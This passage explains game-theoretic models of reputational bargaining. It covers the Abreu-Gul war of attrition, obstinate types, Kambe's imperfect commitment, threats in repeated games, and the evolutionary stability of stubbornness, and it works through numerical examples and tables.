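Besides holding out or surrendering, real negotiators lower their demands slightly, suggest splitting the difference or ask for something in return. Earlier economists who modeled bargaining as a war of attrition mostly assumed that such moves were impossible. Abreu and Gul instead started from a game in which both sides can propose any division, and showed that it reduces to a war of attrition.

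Suppose both demand 0.6, and after five years of deadlock Ana offers an even split. An obstinate Ana would never do that, so Ben now knows that she is flexible, while she still doesn't know whether he is. This is Myerson's one-sided situation with the roles reversed, where even a tiny chance that Ben is obstinate gets him nearly all of his demand almost immediately. He has no reason to accept 0.5, because he will have 0.6 shortly if he keeps insisting. Ana ends up with about 0.4, which she could have had by conceding outright.

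Once one side does something an obstinate type wouldn't do, it can get no more than it would by accepting the other's demand, apart from an amount that shrinks to zero as offers become more frequent. It can't get less either, because it can always accept that demand. So any concession, however small, is worth the same as a complete one, and each side only has to decide when to concede.

This reasoning depends little on whose turn it is to make an offer. Abreu and Gul let the two sides alternate, make offers at the same time, follow an irregular schedule or make very unequal numbers of offers. They require only that each side can make at least one offer in every short interval. As the interval shrinks, the probabilities of the various settlements and dates approach those of the simple concession game, whatever the schedule. This step requires the concession game to have a unique equilibrium,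 because if it had several, different schedules could lead to different ones.

In Rubinstein's model, two equally patient people get unequal shares if one can make offers more often than the other, however short the pauses between offers are. When both sides might be obstinate, the advantage of making more frequent offers disappears as the pauses shrink. An observer who knows the demands, discount rates and reputations can then predict the outcome without knowing how the talks are organized, although a reputation for obstinacy may be at least as hard to estimate as the length of the pauses.

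This independence can fail in the referee's example of an obstinate Ana who demands 0.6 but would take 0.48. Ben can test her by offering 0.48, which only a flexible Ana refuses. Her refusal reveals that she is flexible, and his offer has revealed that he is too, since an obstinate Ben would never have made it. They then agree on Rubinstein's division, which again depends on how quickly each replies. If they reply equally fast, each gets 0.5. If Ben takes six seconds to reply and Ana takes five, she gets 0.545 and he gets 0.455. Ben therefore gives up less by making the test offer than by conceding fully, and how much less depends on their reply times.

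Abreu and Gul think the result might hold again if there were many kinds of obstinate people, including some who never accept less than they demand, but they leave this open. As it stands, the theorem covers opponents whose stated demand is also the least they will accept.

The reduction to a war of attrition also implies that people never haggle, because the first person to concede anything should concede everything. Wolitzky calls this prediction counterfactual in his notes. In the research on union contracts that he summarizes, strikes are more common and last longer when the two sides are more uncertain about each other, which fits the theory. But the strikes usually end in compromise and rarely with one side conceding everything. Buyers and sellers on eBay also split the difference more often than the theory predicts.

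Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite Backus and colleagues (2020), who found that only about a third of negotiations on eBay's Best Offer platform end in immediate agreement and that many end without a deal. In the evenly matched dispute, permanent disagreement happens once in ten thousand cases. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser take the gap as a reason to treat obstinacy as fairly common rather than vanishingly rare. But some of the eBay negotiations may fail simply because the buyer values the item less than the seller does, which leaves no surplus to divide.

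## Choosing how much to demand

So far Ana and Ben have not chosen their own demands. Abreu and Gul's full model gives each of them a list of possible obstinate types, each with its own demand. Ana names a demand from her list. Ben either accepts it or names a demand from his, and if the two demands add up to more than 1, the war of attrition begins. An obstinate bargainer states his or her fixed demand, while a flexible one chooses which obstinate type to imitate.

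### Imitation dilutes a reputation

Suppose Ana is obstinate with probability 1%, and obstinate Anas are spread evenly over ten possible demands, one of which is 0.6. When Ben hears her ask for 0.6, what he concludes depends on how often a flexible Ana would have said the same thing. By Bayes' rule, her reputation becomes

zπ(α) / [zπ(α) + (1 − z)μ(α)],

where π(α) is the fraction of obstinate types who demand α and μ(α) is the probability that a flexible Ana chooses it. If a flexible Ana asks for 0.6 a tenth of the time, her reputation stays at 1%. If she always asks for 0.6, it falls to 0.1%, and if she does so only one time in a hundred, it rises to 9%. The more often flexible people make a demand, the less convincing it is.

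This limits how many flexible players will make the same demand. Suppose Ana can only ask for 0.6, both players discount the future at 10% a year, and each is obstinate with probability 1%. Half of the obstinate Bens demand 0.5 and the other half 0.7. If every flexible Ben asked for 0.5, a Ben who asked for 0.7 would have to be obstinate. A flexible Ana would give in to him at once, so flexible Bens would switch to 0.7. But if they all asked for 0.7, a flexible Ben would be behind in the race and earn only the 0.4 that Ana's demand leaves him. He would do better to ask for 0.5.

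In equilibrium a flexible Ben asks for 0.5 with probability 86% and for 0.7 with probability 14%. Asking for 0.5 gives him a reputation of 0.6%, and Ana accepts immediately 39% of the time. Asking for 0.7 gives him a reputation of 3.5%, because few flexible Bens do it, but Ana accepts immediately only 13% of the time. Both demands are worth 0.44 to him. If one were worth more, flexible Bens would choose it more often until the advantage disappeared. Abreu and Gul use this adjustment to prove that all equilibria of the larger game lead to the same distribution of outcomes.

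If obstinacy on both sides is much rarer, at one in a million, a flexible Ben's expected share rises to 0.49. He makes the greedy demand of 0.7 only about once in eighty negotiations, even though half of all obstinate Bens still make it.

### Greed slows a reputation down

The reason lies in the concession rates. Ana's reputation reaches certainty before Ben's if

(ln z_A / ln z_B) × (r_A / r_B) × (1 − α_B) / (1 − α_A) < 1,

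where z_A and z_B are their reputations once both have stated their demands. Raising α_A makes the left side larger, which hurts her, as it did in the earlier dispute where she asked for 0.6 against his 0.5. The less she leaves him, the more slowly her reputation grows.

The table gives the probability that Ana has to concede at once when Ben holds out for 0.5 and the two are equally patient and equally likely to be obstinate.

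| Ana's demand | Both reputations 1% | Both 1 in 10,000 | Both 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 99.6% | 99.97% |

When Ben was certainly flexible, Ana could demand 0.8 and get almost all of it with only a 1% chance of being obstinate. If Ben asks for half and also has a 1% chance of being obstinate, Ana surrenders immediately 94% of the time. The extreme demand therefore does worse than the moderate one, as long as Ben might never give up the moderate one.

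Rarer obstinacy makes greed costlier because it makes the race longer. A reputation that starts at one in a million has much further to grow than one that starts at 1%, and over a long race the faster growth rate outweighs any fixed advantage at the start. If j's initial reputation is at most K times i's, the chance that j concedes immediately is at least

1 − K·z_i^(1 − λ_j/λ_i).

When i has the higher concession rate, the exponent is positive and the second term vanishes as z_i shrinks, for any K. Even if Ana's reputation were always a hundred times Ben's, she would lose with any demand above 0.5 once both reputations were small enough.

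### The rare-obstinacy limit

These pieces give a prediction for the *rare-obstinacy limit*, in which the probability of obstinate types shrinks toward zero on both sides. Abreu and Gul assume that the two probabilities shrink at the same rate, so their ratio converges to a positive number.

In a long race, the side that loses more interest by waiting has to give in. Ana loses r_A(1 − α_B) a year by refusing Ben's offer, and Ben loses r_B(1 − α_A) by refusing hers. She therefore looks for a demand x at which accepting exactly the matching division would cost them equally to postpone:

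r_A·x = r_B(1 − x), so x = r_B / (r_A + r_B).

If Ana asks for x and Ben asks for more than the remaining 1 − x, he is offering her less than x. She therefore loses less than r_A·x by waiting, while he still loses r_B(1 − x), which equals r_A·x. Ana wins the race, and in the limit Ben concedes at the start. She can therefore secure about x whatever Ben does.

With discount rates of 5% for Ana and 10% for Ben, x is two thirds. If she asks for 0.66 and he asks for 0.40, she loses 0.030 a year by waiting and he loses 0.034, so he gives in. Ben can use the same method to secure one third. The two guarantees add up to the whole surplus, so neither can get noticeably more and almost nothing is lost to delay.

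In general, player i gets about r_j/(r_i + r_j). This is the same division as in Rubinstein's game with very frequent offers, though the reasoning doesn't depend on whose turn it is to make an offer. Neither who states a demand first nor the relative frequency of the different obstinate types affects the result. If only one obstinate Ana in ten demands x, her starting reputation is ten times smaller, but a fixed factor of ten doesn't matter when the race is long.

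The list of types must include a demand close to x. Abreu and Gul prove that each player is guaranteed the largest available demand below r_j/(r_i + r_j). If obstinate Anas only ever demand 0.3 or 0.9 and Ana is as patient as Ben, she is guaranteed only 0.3. If instead every possible share has an obstinate demand within one percentage point of it, each side eventually gets within two points of the predicted share, and the two together lose at most four points to delay. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) gives such a rich list an economic interpretation, in which people can acquire a reputation for obstinacy by repeating any one demand. The result also holds when types who demand everything are added.

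In the earlier analysis, two evenly matched bargainers who both demanded 0.6 lost a fifth of the surplus, however rare obstinacy was, because they could demand nothing else. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found a similar loss in a symmetric model with several types. Abreu and Gul attribute it to the symmetry. It arises only if there is a pair of demands for which both sides lose exactly the same amount by waiting. If no pair on the two lists has that property, delay disappears in the limit, even when the lists are short.

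That argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because obstinacy may have to be extremely rare before the limit is a good approximation. Suppose Ana can demand only 0.60 and Ben only 0.61. Waiting costs her slightly less than it costs him, so in the limit he concedes at once. But when each is obstinate with probability one in a million, he does so only 29% of the time. For him to do so 90% of the time, that probability would have to be one in 10⁴⁰. The prediction about greedy demands is much more robust. If Ana demands 0.8 and Ben demands 0.5, she usually concedes at once even when each is obstinate with probability 1%.

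### When an extreme demand wins

Moderate demands do well because the two sides are roughly comparable. Abreu and Gul's Proposition 3 covers cases where they are not. If Ana becomes more and more patient relative to Ben while the probabilities of obstinacy stay fixed, a flexible Ana's payoff rises to at least (1 − z_B) times the largest demand on her list. The same bound applies if Ana becomes almost certain to be obstinate. If Ben's probability of obstinacy shrinks to zero while hers stays fixed, her payoff approaches her largest demand, as in Myerson's one-sided game.

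Under the race condition, if Ana and Ben have equal reputations, her demand of 0.9 draws level with his 0.5 only if she is five times as patient as he is. If they are equally patient and her reputation is 1%, his would have to be one in ten billion, so she would need to look a hundred million times as likely to be obstinate. A large advantage in patience can therefore support a greedy demand, but a large enough advantage in apparent stubbornness is available mainly against somebody whom everyone knows to be flexible.

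### Commitment that comes after the demand

Abreu and Gul take the list of obstinate demands as given, and it is hard to say where the list comes from. Shinsuke Kambe's *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment* (1994), written after Abreu and Gul had circulated an early draft, does without it. Both players start out flexible and can demand anything. After stating a demand, player i becomes committed to it with a known probability z_i, and the other player can't tell whether this has happened. People do sometimes become attached to a position because they have taken it in public.

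This change removes the dilution problem. Nobody is obstinate when the demands are made, so a demand carries no information about its maker, and Ana's reputation is z_A whatever she asks for. All that remains is the race. In equilibrium the two demands add up to exactly one, and they are the ones that would produce a tie:

(ln z_i / ln z_j) × (r_i / r_j) × (1 − α_j) / (1 − α_i) = 1, with α_i + α_j = 1.

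Since 1 − α_j is α_i, and 1 − α_i is α_j, the first equation becomes α_i·r_i·ln z_i = α_j·r_j·ln z_j, and the solution is

α_i = r_j ln z_j / (r_i ln z_i + r_j ln z_j).

The April 2020 draft of Fanning and Wolitzky's survey has ln z_i in the numerator instead of ln z_j. That version contradicts the survey's tie condition, and if both sides were equally patient, it would give the larger share to the side less likely to be obstinate.

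Suppose Ana and Ben are equally patient, and Ana gets stuck with probability 10% and Ben with probability 1%. Her share is 4.605/(2.303 + 4.605), or two thirds. If she demanded 0.75 while Ben demanded one third, her reputation for being stuck would grow too slowly to keep up with his, and she would have to concede at once with probability 44%. If she were flexible, she would expect no more than the two thirds that his demand leaves her, and if she were stuck, she would do worse. If she demanded less than two thirds, she would get less than she could have.

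| Ana's chance of becoming stuck | Ben's chance | Ana's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 1% | 54% |
| 10% | 1% | 67% |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 75% |
| 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 51% |

The second row contrasts with the earlier dispute, in which both sides had to demand 0.6. In that dispute, raising Ana's reputation from 1% to 2% raised her expected share from 0.40 to 0.50, and doubling it would have had the same effect if both sides had started at one in a million. When both can adjust their demands, the same doubling raises her share by four percentage points at 1% and by only about one point when obstinacy is very rare. Ben responds to a slightly more stubborn-looking opponent by asking for slightly less, and they settle immediately. Small differences in apparent stubbornness have large effects mainly when people can't change what they ask for.

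If both probabilities shrink at the same rate, the ratio of their logarithms approaches one and the shares approach r_j/(r_i + r_j), as in Abreu and Gul's model. Kambe also considered probabilities that shrink at different exponential rates. For example, the probabilities might fall from 1% and one in a million to 0.1% and one in a billion. Their logarithms stay in the ratio of one to three, so with equal patience Ana keeps her 75% however rare obstinacy becomes. The limiting shares r_j/(r_i + r_j) therefore depend on the assumption that the two probabilities shrink together, which the theory does not establish for any particular pair of people.

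The published version, *Bargaining with imperfect commitment* (1999), concludes that a bargainer gains power by being more patient or more likely to be stubborn. Unlike Abreu and Gul's model, Kambe's predicts immediate agreement even when stubbornness is common, at least if the players don't randomize over their demands.

The timing of commitment is crucial. In *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025), people know from the start whether they are stubborn, and even the stubborn ones then choose what to demand. Any feasible payoff can arise in equilibrium when stubborn people are rare, but when they are common, the outcome is either immediate agreement or a long delay.

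Fanning and Wolitzky, discussing an earlier version, attribute the multiplicity to signalling. If a stubborn Ana can choose her demand, it may reveal something about her, and equilibrium does little to restrict what Ben infers from a demand he didn't expect. He might take anything above 0.4 as a sign that she is flexible, which would give her a good reason to ask for 0.4. He can't reason this way in Abreu and Gul's model, because for each demand on the list there are some obstinate Anas who always make it, whatever he infers. In Kambe's model, Ana becomes committed only after making her demand, so the demand can't reveal whether she is committed. The formula for the rare-obstinacy limit thus depends on stubborn people not choosing their demands strategically.

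### Threats and changing demands

Obstinate people might also do more than repeat the same demand. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) ask whether a bargainer should increase her demand over time, punish an improved offer as a sign of weakness, or set a deadline after which her own offer lapses. They allow obstinate types to do any of these. They also let the two sides affect each other's income while negotiating, as two countries do through their trade policies before signing a treaty.

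As the probability of obstinate types goes to zero, the outcome between equally patient bargainers approaches Nash's 1953 solution, known as *Nash bargaining with threats*. Each side first chooses how it will behave if there is no agreement. The resulting incomes are the fallback outcome, and Nash's original rule divides the gains from agreeing. Each side chooses its threat with this division in mind.

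Suppose Ana and Ben could share an income of one unit a year by cooperating, and each earns 0.2 a year without a deal. They split the unit evenly. Now suppose Ana can threaten a price war that would reduce Ben's income to nothing and her own to 0.1. The gains from agreement grow to 0.9, and she gets her 0.1 plus half of those gains, or 0.55. The threat raises her share because a price war would reduce Ben's income by more than hers.

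Reputational bargaining reaches the same conclusion through the concession rates. During the price war, Ben loses the full value of Ana's offer by waiting, while Ana loses only the difference between Ben's offer to her and 0.1. If she asks for 0.55 and he asks for 0.50, Ben gives up 0.45 a year by waiting and Ana gives up 0.40, so he loses the race. Without the price war, he would give up 0.25 and she would give up 0.30, so she would lose it. A bargainer who wants to win should therefore make a moderate demand and choose a way of waiting that causes large losses for her opponent and small ones for herself.

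Abreu and Pearce prove that, when obstinacy is rare, a flexible player can secure almost this payoff by demanding the Nash share in every period and carrying out the Nash threat until the other side accepts. This posture works even against more elaborate ones. Ben might imitate somebody who becomes tougher each year or who rewards Ana for good behavior, and at some moments she might then be less likely to give in than he is, so that her reputation grows more slowly than his. Over the whole contest, though, she concedes at the higher rate, so her reputation grows faster overall and he has to give in at the start. The result requires only that each side's list of types include the one with this simple posture. Without obstinate types, the same game has so many equilibria that theory gives almost no prediction about who gets what.

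The proof relies on the strong assumption that every obstinate person announces a complete plan at the start and then follows it. Only a flexible person may lie about her plan. So when Ana claims to be the type who never budges, Ben knows that she is either exactly that type or flexible.

*Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* (Wolitzky, 2011) drops this assumption and shows that the prediction can fail. In its example, Ana and Ben repeat a prisoner's dilemma until they sign a contract. Each earns 1 per period if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other loses 1. The tough type defects and insists on an income of 1. If this is the only obstinate type, two flexible players each get 1.

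Wolitzky then adds "soft" types, who behave like the tough type but at some random moment accept whatever the other side is offering. If there are nine soft types for every tough one, a player who looks tough is quite likely to give in, so a flexible Ben demands everything and waits. With a discount rate of 10%, he accepts Ana's demand only after 23 years, when he is sure she is the tough type. An income of 1 that starts 23 years from now is worth only 0.1 to her today, so imitating the tough type is now a very poor strategy.

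Once players no longer gain by pretending to be obstinate, the pretence can't determine the division. Wolitzky lets flexible players prove at the start that they are flexible. In equilibrium both do so and then agree on whatever division they expect, since refusing would mean a 23-year wait. Ana's payoff can be anything between 0.1 and 1.9 out of a total of 2. Greater patience doesn't narrow this range, because halving the discount rate doubles the wait.

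The main theorem extends this to other games. For any initial mix of obstinate types, Wolitzky constructs another that keeps every original type and the same total probability of obstinacy, but allows almost any efficient division. He notes that the construction needs a large proportion of soft types. With one soft type for every tough one, the range in the example shrinks to between 0.5 and 1.5. Still, an observer who knows only that some people never budge can't predict the division. The observer would also need to know how many people who look equally firm would give in if the other side waited, which is hard to tell in advance.

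### Uncertain patience

All of these models assume that Ana and Ben know each other's discount rates. *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) lets Ana be unsure how patient Ben is. Suppose her rate is 10%, and there is a 90% chance that Ben's is 20% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. In the rare-obstinacy limit, she would get two thirds if she knew he was impatient and one third if she knew he was patient.

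When obstinate types repeat a fixed demand, Ana gets about one third in either case. The impatient Bens who bluff give in first. At a constant concession rate λ_B, they have all conceded by time 2.3/λ_B, when nine tenths of all Bens have dropped out. But the whole contest can last 13.8/λ_B if obstinate types are one in a million, and twice that if they are one in a trillion. As obstinate types become rarer, Ana would spend nearly all of a long contest facing patient opponents, and the contest against them determines who is stronger. The impatient Ben benefits from being mistaken for a much rarer type, as in the Coase conjecture.

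Convergence to the limit is slow here too. At one in a million, the impatient Bens would still account for a sixth of the longest possible contest.

The result changes if Ben can stay silent before making his first counterdemand. In the original model, silence would reveal that he is flexible, because every obstinate Ben makes his demand immediately. Abreu and colleagues add obstinate Bens who wait for various lengths of time before naming a demand and then never change it. A patient Ben can now imitate them and use silence to show that he loses little by waiting. An impatient Ben loses more from the same silence. In many cases he accepts Ana's demand at the start with some probability or makes a more modest counterdemand almost immediately, and otherwise he waits for a while too.

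When Ana is unsure how patient Ben is, agreement may take a long time even if obstinacy is vanishingly rare. If Ben is unlikely enough to be patient, Ana asks for more than she would demand of a patient Ben, and does better than the third she would get from him for certain. If Ben is likely enough to be patient, she demands what she would of a patient Ben, and they settle almost at once. Fixed demands are therefore an adequate simplification when the only doubt is about obstinacy. When Ana also doubts Ben's patience, her share depends on whether obstinate people ever wait before stating their demands.

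## Being obstinate versus seeming obstinate

An obstinate bargainer does worse than a flexible one who imitates it, because only the imitator can eventually give in. In the evenly matched dispute, where Ana and Ben both demand 0.6, have discount rates of 10% a year and are each obstinate with probability 1%, a flexible Ana expects 0.4, while a truly obstinate Ana expects 0.3996.

The obstinate Ana gets something only if Ben concedes, so Abreu and Gul find her payoff by multiplying her demand by the discounted probability that he does. Ben concedes at a rate of 0.2 a year until year 23, when only obstinate Bens are left. She therefore expects

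0.6 × 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) × (1 − e^(−0.3 × 23)) ≈ 0.4 × 0.999 = 0.3996.

A flexible Ana could hold out for the same 23 years. By then she would know that Ben was obstinate, and she would accept the 0.4 he leaves her, which an obstinate Ana would refuse. This is the only difference between them, and it matters only if Ben is obstinate, which has a probability of 1%. Since 0.4 received in 23 years is worth 0.04 today, the difference has an expected value of 0.0004 today.

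Sanktjohanser calls the missing piece the "option value of concession." It can be tiny but never negative, because a flexible Ana can do everything an obstinate Ana would do. Becoming obstinate in secret therefore gains Ana nothing, since Ben treats her the same either way.

The loss from being obstinate grows as obstinacy becomes more common. A flexible Ana would expect 0.4 whether each side were obstinate with probability 10% or 50%, but an obstinate Ana would expect 0.387 at 10% and only 0.259 at 50%. Larger demands shrink the loss because they make the contest longer. If both sides demanded 0.8 and each were obstinate with probability 10%, the contest could last 69 years, and the right to concede at the end would be worth only 0.00002 today.

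Ben's beliefs matter far more. The next table keeps his reputation at 1% and varies the probability he assigns to Ana being obstinate.

| Ana's reputation | A flexible Ana expects | An obstinate Ana expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4000 | 0.3996 |
| 2% | 0.5000 | 0.4994 |
| 10% | 0.5800 | 0.5787 |
| 50% | 0.5960 | 0.5932 |
| Certain | 0.5980 | 0.5940 |

When Ben is certain that Ana is obstinate, he concedes at once unless he is obstinate too, so she expects 99% of 0.6, or 0.594. She would do slightly better if she were flexible and Ben were wrongly certain that she was obstinate. Raising her reputation from 1% to 10% brings her more than nine tenths of the possible gain, so she has little need for Ben to be certain.

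Ben can't tell people in Ana's position apart, so they all share one reputation. If he learns that more of them have become obstinate, he will concede more readily to all of them, including those who have stayed flexible. Each of them would therefore rather stay flexible and let the others be obstinate. The benefit also disappears if more people in Ben's position become obstinate too. When both reputations rise from 1% to 2%, a flexible Ana's payoff returns to 0.4. The table also assumes that nobody can change a demand of 0.6. In Kambe's model, where people can, the same increase in reputation is worth much less.

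### How obstinate people could survive

If people copy whatever has worked for others, a type that earns 0.3996 where another earns 0.4 should gradually die out, and the reputation would die out with it. In *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, Abreu and Sethi (2003) looked for conditions under which this doesn't happen. They assume that being flexible slightly lowers a person's payoff, since judging when to concede takes more thought than repeating a number.

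Any cost of sophistication, however small, rules out a population made up entirely of flexible people. Two of them would split the surplus evenly, but a newcomer who simply insisted on half would get the same share without bearing that cost.

In the evenly matched dispute, an obstinate person does better than a flexible one if the cost exceeds just 0.0004 of the surplus. Suppose the cost is 0.001 of the surplus and 0.6 is the only demand an obstinate person can make. Obstinate people then do better than flexible ones when they make up less than about 1.8% of the population and worse when they make up more, so their share settles at about 1.8%.

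That population could still be invaded by people who insist on 0.7. No flexible person asks for 0.7, so flexible opponents would take the demand as genuine and give in. Abreu and Sethi therefore require that all types in a stable population earn the same on average and that any small group of newcomers do worse. As Fanning and Wolitzky report, the main theorem is that wherever some people insist on α, there must also be people who insist on 1 − α. The latter will let an opponent have α but no more, so a newcomer who asks for more than α never reaches agreement with them.

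The balance is easiest to see without flexible people. Suppose a fraction p of the population is greedy and insists on 0.6 of the surplus, while the rest are modest and insist on 0.4. When a greedy person meets a modest one, each gets what they demand. Two modest people split the surplus evenly, and two greedy people get nothing. A greedy person therefore averages 0.6(1 − p) and a modest one averages 0.4p + 0.5(1 − p). These are equal when p is one fifth, and everyone then averages 0.48. With demands of 0.8 and 0.2, three fifths of the population are greedy and everyone averages only 0.32. For demands of α and 1 − α, the greedy fraction is 2α − 1 and the average payoff is 2α(1 − α), which falls toward zero as α approaches one.

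A flexible newcomer would do well in either population. Where the demands are 0.6 and 0.4, the newcomer would get 0.4 from greedy opponents and 0.6 from modest ones, for an average of 0.56. Flexible people would therefore spread unless flexibility carried a payoff penalty of more than 0.08. In Abreu and Sethi's full model, they coexist with a pair of obstinate types when this penalty is small enough.

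Any demand above one half can belong to such a pair, so evolution explains why obstinate people exist but not how greedy they are. According to the working-paper version of *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*, stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire surplus. Obstinate people are most common at the two extremes, where delay destroys almost none or almost all of the surplus.

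The advantage obstinacy gets from being simple also depends on how varied people's dealings are. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* finds that when people face only one kind of game, a penalty for complicated strategies favors a fixed action. Across many kinds of games, someone who relies on fixed actions has to remember a different one for each, so a general preference, such as concern for others, may be simpler to follow.

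A norm of equal division may not survive greedier demands. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, let people choose between obstinate strategies and responsive ones, which adapt to the opponent, and describe the responsive strategies as destabilizing. Someone who demands more than half gets nothing when everyone else insists on half, but does well against people who accept whatever an obstinate opponent leaves them.

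### Reasons to refuse

An obstinate type in Abreu and Gul's model turns down half the surplus for no stated reason. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Deepal Basak in which the refusal has a reason. Each bargainer has a private *reservation value*, the smallest share the bargainer would prefer to no deal. Suppose Ana's is usually zero but occasionally 0.6. When it is 0.6, she would rather walk away than take 0.59, so she insists on 0.6 out of ordinary self-interest. When it is zero, she imitates that behavior for a while before conceding.

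The result is the same war of attrition, again with only one equilibrium. In most models of haggling over a price, people who gain less from a deal also lose less when it is delayed, so they can use delay to signal how little they want it. Basak's bargainers can't do this, because both kinds of Ana care equally about getting a share above 0.6 sooner and differ only in their attitude to smaller shares.

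If obstinacy is a preference of this kind, how much it harms Ana depends on whether we judge by her preferences or by her money. If she would truly rather have nothing than 0.4, she doesn't regret a permanent deadlock with an obstinate Ben, but she has still lost 0.4 in money.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, show that any committed plan can be a rational response to some set of beliefs. Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player may be committed to tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. They replace the committed player with a "twin" who is free to do anything and maximizes the sum of the payoffs from each round. The twin is unsure what those payoffs are. It believes that its plan makes a noticeable difference only against a few unusual opponents. It considers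 these opponents very unlikely, but tit-for-tat is best against them, so it plays tit-for-tat. Because the twin behaves exactly like the committed player, ordinary players face the same situation as before.

The construction requires the twin to have intricate beliefs and not to know its own payoffs, which Weinstein and Yildiz single out as a limitation. They also prove that in some games reputations have no effect if everyone's payoffs are known to be close to the standard ones. Because the construction can justify any plan, it doesn't help decide which kinds of obstinacy to expect.

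People who know they won't be able to back down may choose their demands carefully. Sanktjohanser gives the example of Theresa May, the British prime minister who announced "red lines" for the Brexit negotiations. Such a leader usually knows better than her counterparts how much a retreat would hurt her at home, and she chooses her red lines with that in mind.

Sanktjohanser works out an equilibrium in which each side is stubborn with probability 10% and everyone asks for either one third or four fifths. A flexible person expects 0.3708 and a stubborn one 0.3619. This gap is much wider than 0.0004, mostly because of meetings between a person who demands four fifths and one who demands a third. In such a meeting, the person demanding four fifths expects 0.667 if flexible and 0.643 if stubborn, since a stubborn person can't back down if the modest opponent turns out to be stubborn too.

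This risk can make stubborn people the more moderate ones. In another of Sanktjohanser's equilibria, half the population is stubborn and asks for a third, while flexible people ask for four fifths. When the two kinds meet, the flexible person gives in immediately. Fights occur only between two flexible people, so a long dispute is a sign of flexibility. Flexible people have an expected payoff of 0.433, and stubborn people 0.417. A stubborn person who asked for four fifths instead would never reach agreement with the stubborn half of the population.

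The model has many equilibria, but it yields a single prediction if there are also a few obstinate people of Abreu and Gul's kind, who always insist on exactly half. As both kinds of obstinacy become vanishingly rare, equally patient people who draw on the same set of demands each expect to get half.

### Toughness that others can see

Evolution might also favor a general taste for driving a hard bargain. Economists study such tastes by assuming that people act on their preferences, and that preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, start from evidence that people overvalue what they own and judge disputes in their own favor. These biases make people tougher bargainers, which may raise their material payoffs if opponents can see the toughness and adjust to it. Heifetz and Segev find that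 the population ends up moderately tough under an important class of bargaining procedures.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose the surplus varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across negotiations, and two unbiased people always split it evenly. Each averages 0.25. Now suppose Ana becomes tough and treats a third of a unit as the least she could accept. If Ben can see this, he gives her that third and they split the rest evenly. If the surplus is smaller than a third, they fail to agree. Her average rises to 0.33 and his falls to 0.11.

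If Ben can't see her toughness, he keeps offering half. She refuses whenever that is less than a third of a unit, and her average falls to 0.14.

When both bargainers can become tough and both can see it, each insists on a quarter of a unit and neither gains by changing that amount. They then fail to agree whenever the surplus is smaller than one half, and each gets 0.19 on average. Both would be better off if neither could become tough, but either would lose by giving up toughness alone.

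*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) finds that visibility plays a similar role in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People committed to rejecting low offers die out unless the proposer can observe the commitment directly. In a two-stage game where both sides make demands, tough behavior survives and can waste almost the whole surplus.

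Many biases, including toughness, could benefit a player when others can see them. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that in almost every game, and for almost any way of distorting a player's view of the payoffs, some degree of distortion is favored. The distortion need not extend beyond bargaining. Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, study biases that emerge during bargaining and make negotiators value things differently than they would elsewhere.

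Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) give the most general treatment of visibility in *Evolution of Preferences*. In their model, people see each other's preferences perfectly, not at all, or some of the time. If preferences are invisible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, where nobody could get a higher material payoff by acting differently. A hidden taste for refusing good offers therefore has no lasting advantage.

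If preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient. The calculation above led to wasteful toughness because people in it could differ only in how tough they were. With a wider range of preferences, newcomers could be as tough as everyone else toward the existing population but generous toward each other, so they would do better than the rest and spread. Visibility therefore rewards toughness toward others most reliably when it comes with a willingness to make peace with one's own kind, which a plain obstinate type lacks. Dekel and colleagues also find that even a slight chance of seeing the other person's preferences can undermine some wasteful outcomes that would be stable if preferences were hidden.

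Partial visibility can still make a single negotiation worse. In *Social Value of Public Information in Bargaining*, Basak (2024) finds that public news about a bargainer's commitment reduces the losses from delay only if it can change which side is stronger. In the earlier dispute, where Ana's reputation is 2% and Ben's is 1%, flexible bargainers expect a total of 0.90. If news moves Ana's reputation to either 1% or 3%, with equal probability, she then expects 0.40 or 0.53, Ben expects 0.40 either way, and the total averages about 0.87.

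News that moves Ben's reputation to 0.5% or 1.5% has no effect on the average, because he remains the weaker side. More decisive news about him helps. If it either shows that he is flexible or raises his reputation to 10%, one side is so clearly ahead that they nearly always settle at once and lose almost nothing.

### Sending somebody tougher

A bargainer who can't change her own preferences can send someone with different ones to bargain for her. Ana might hire an agent, forbid any settlement below 0.6 and pay a commission on whatever the agent gets above that. The agent then has no reason to accept 0.5, even though Ana would.

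For this to work, Ben has to know about the contract and believe that Ana can't quietly replace it. If he can't see the contract, the agent is in the same position as somebody who has become obstinate in secret, and Ben's response depends on how often he thinks people sign such contracts. Sanktjohanser suggests this reading of the model in early slides, using private profit-sharing rules between chief executives and their managers as the example. If Ben also hires an agent who can't accept less than 0.6, the two agents will never agree.

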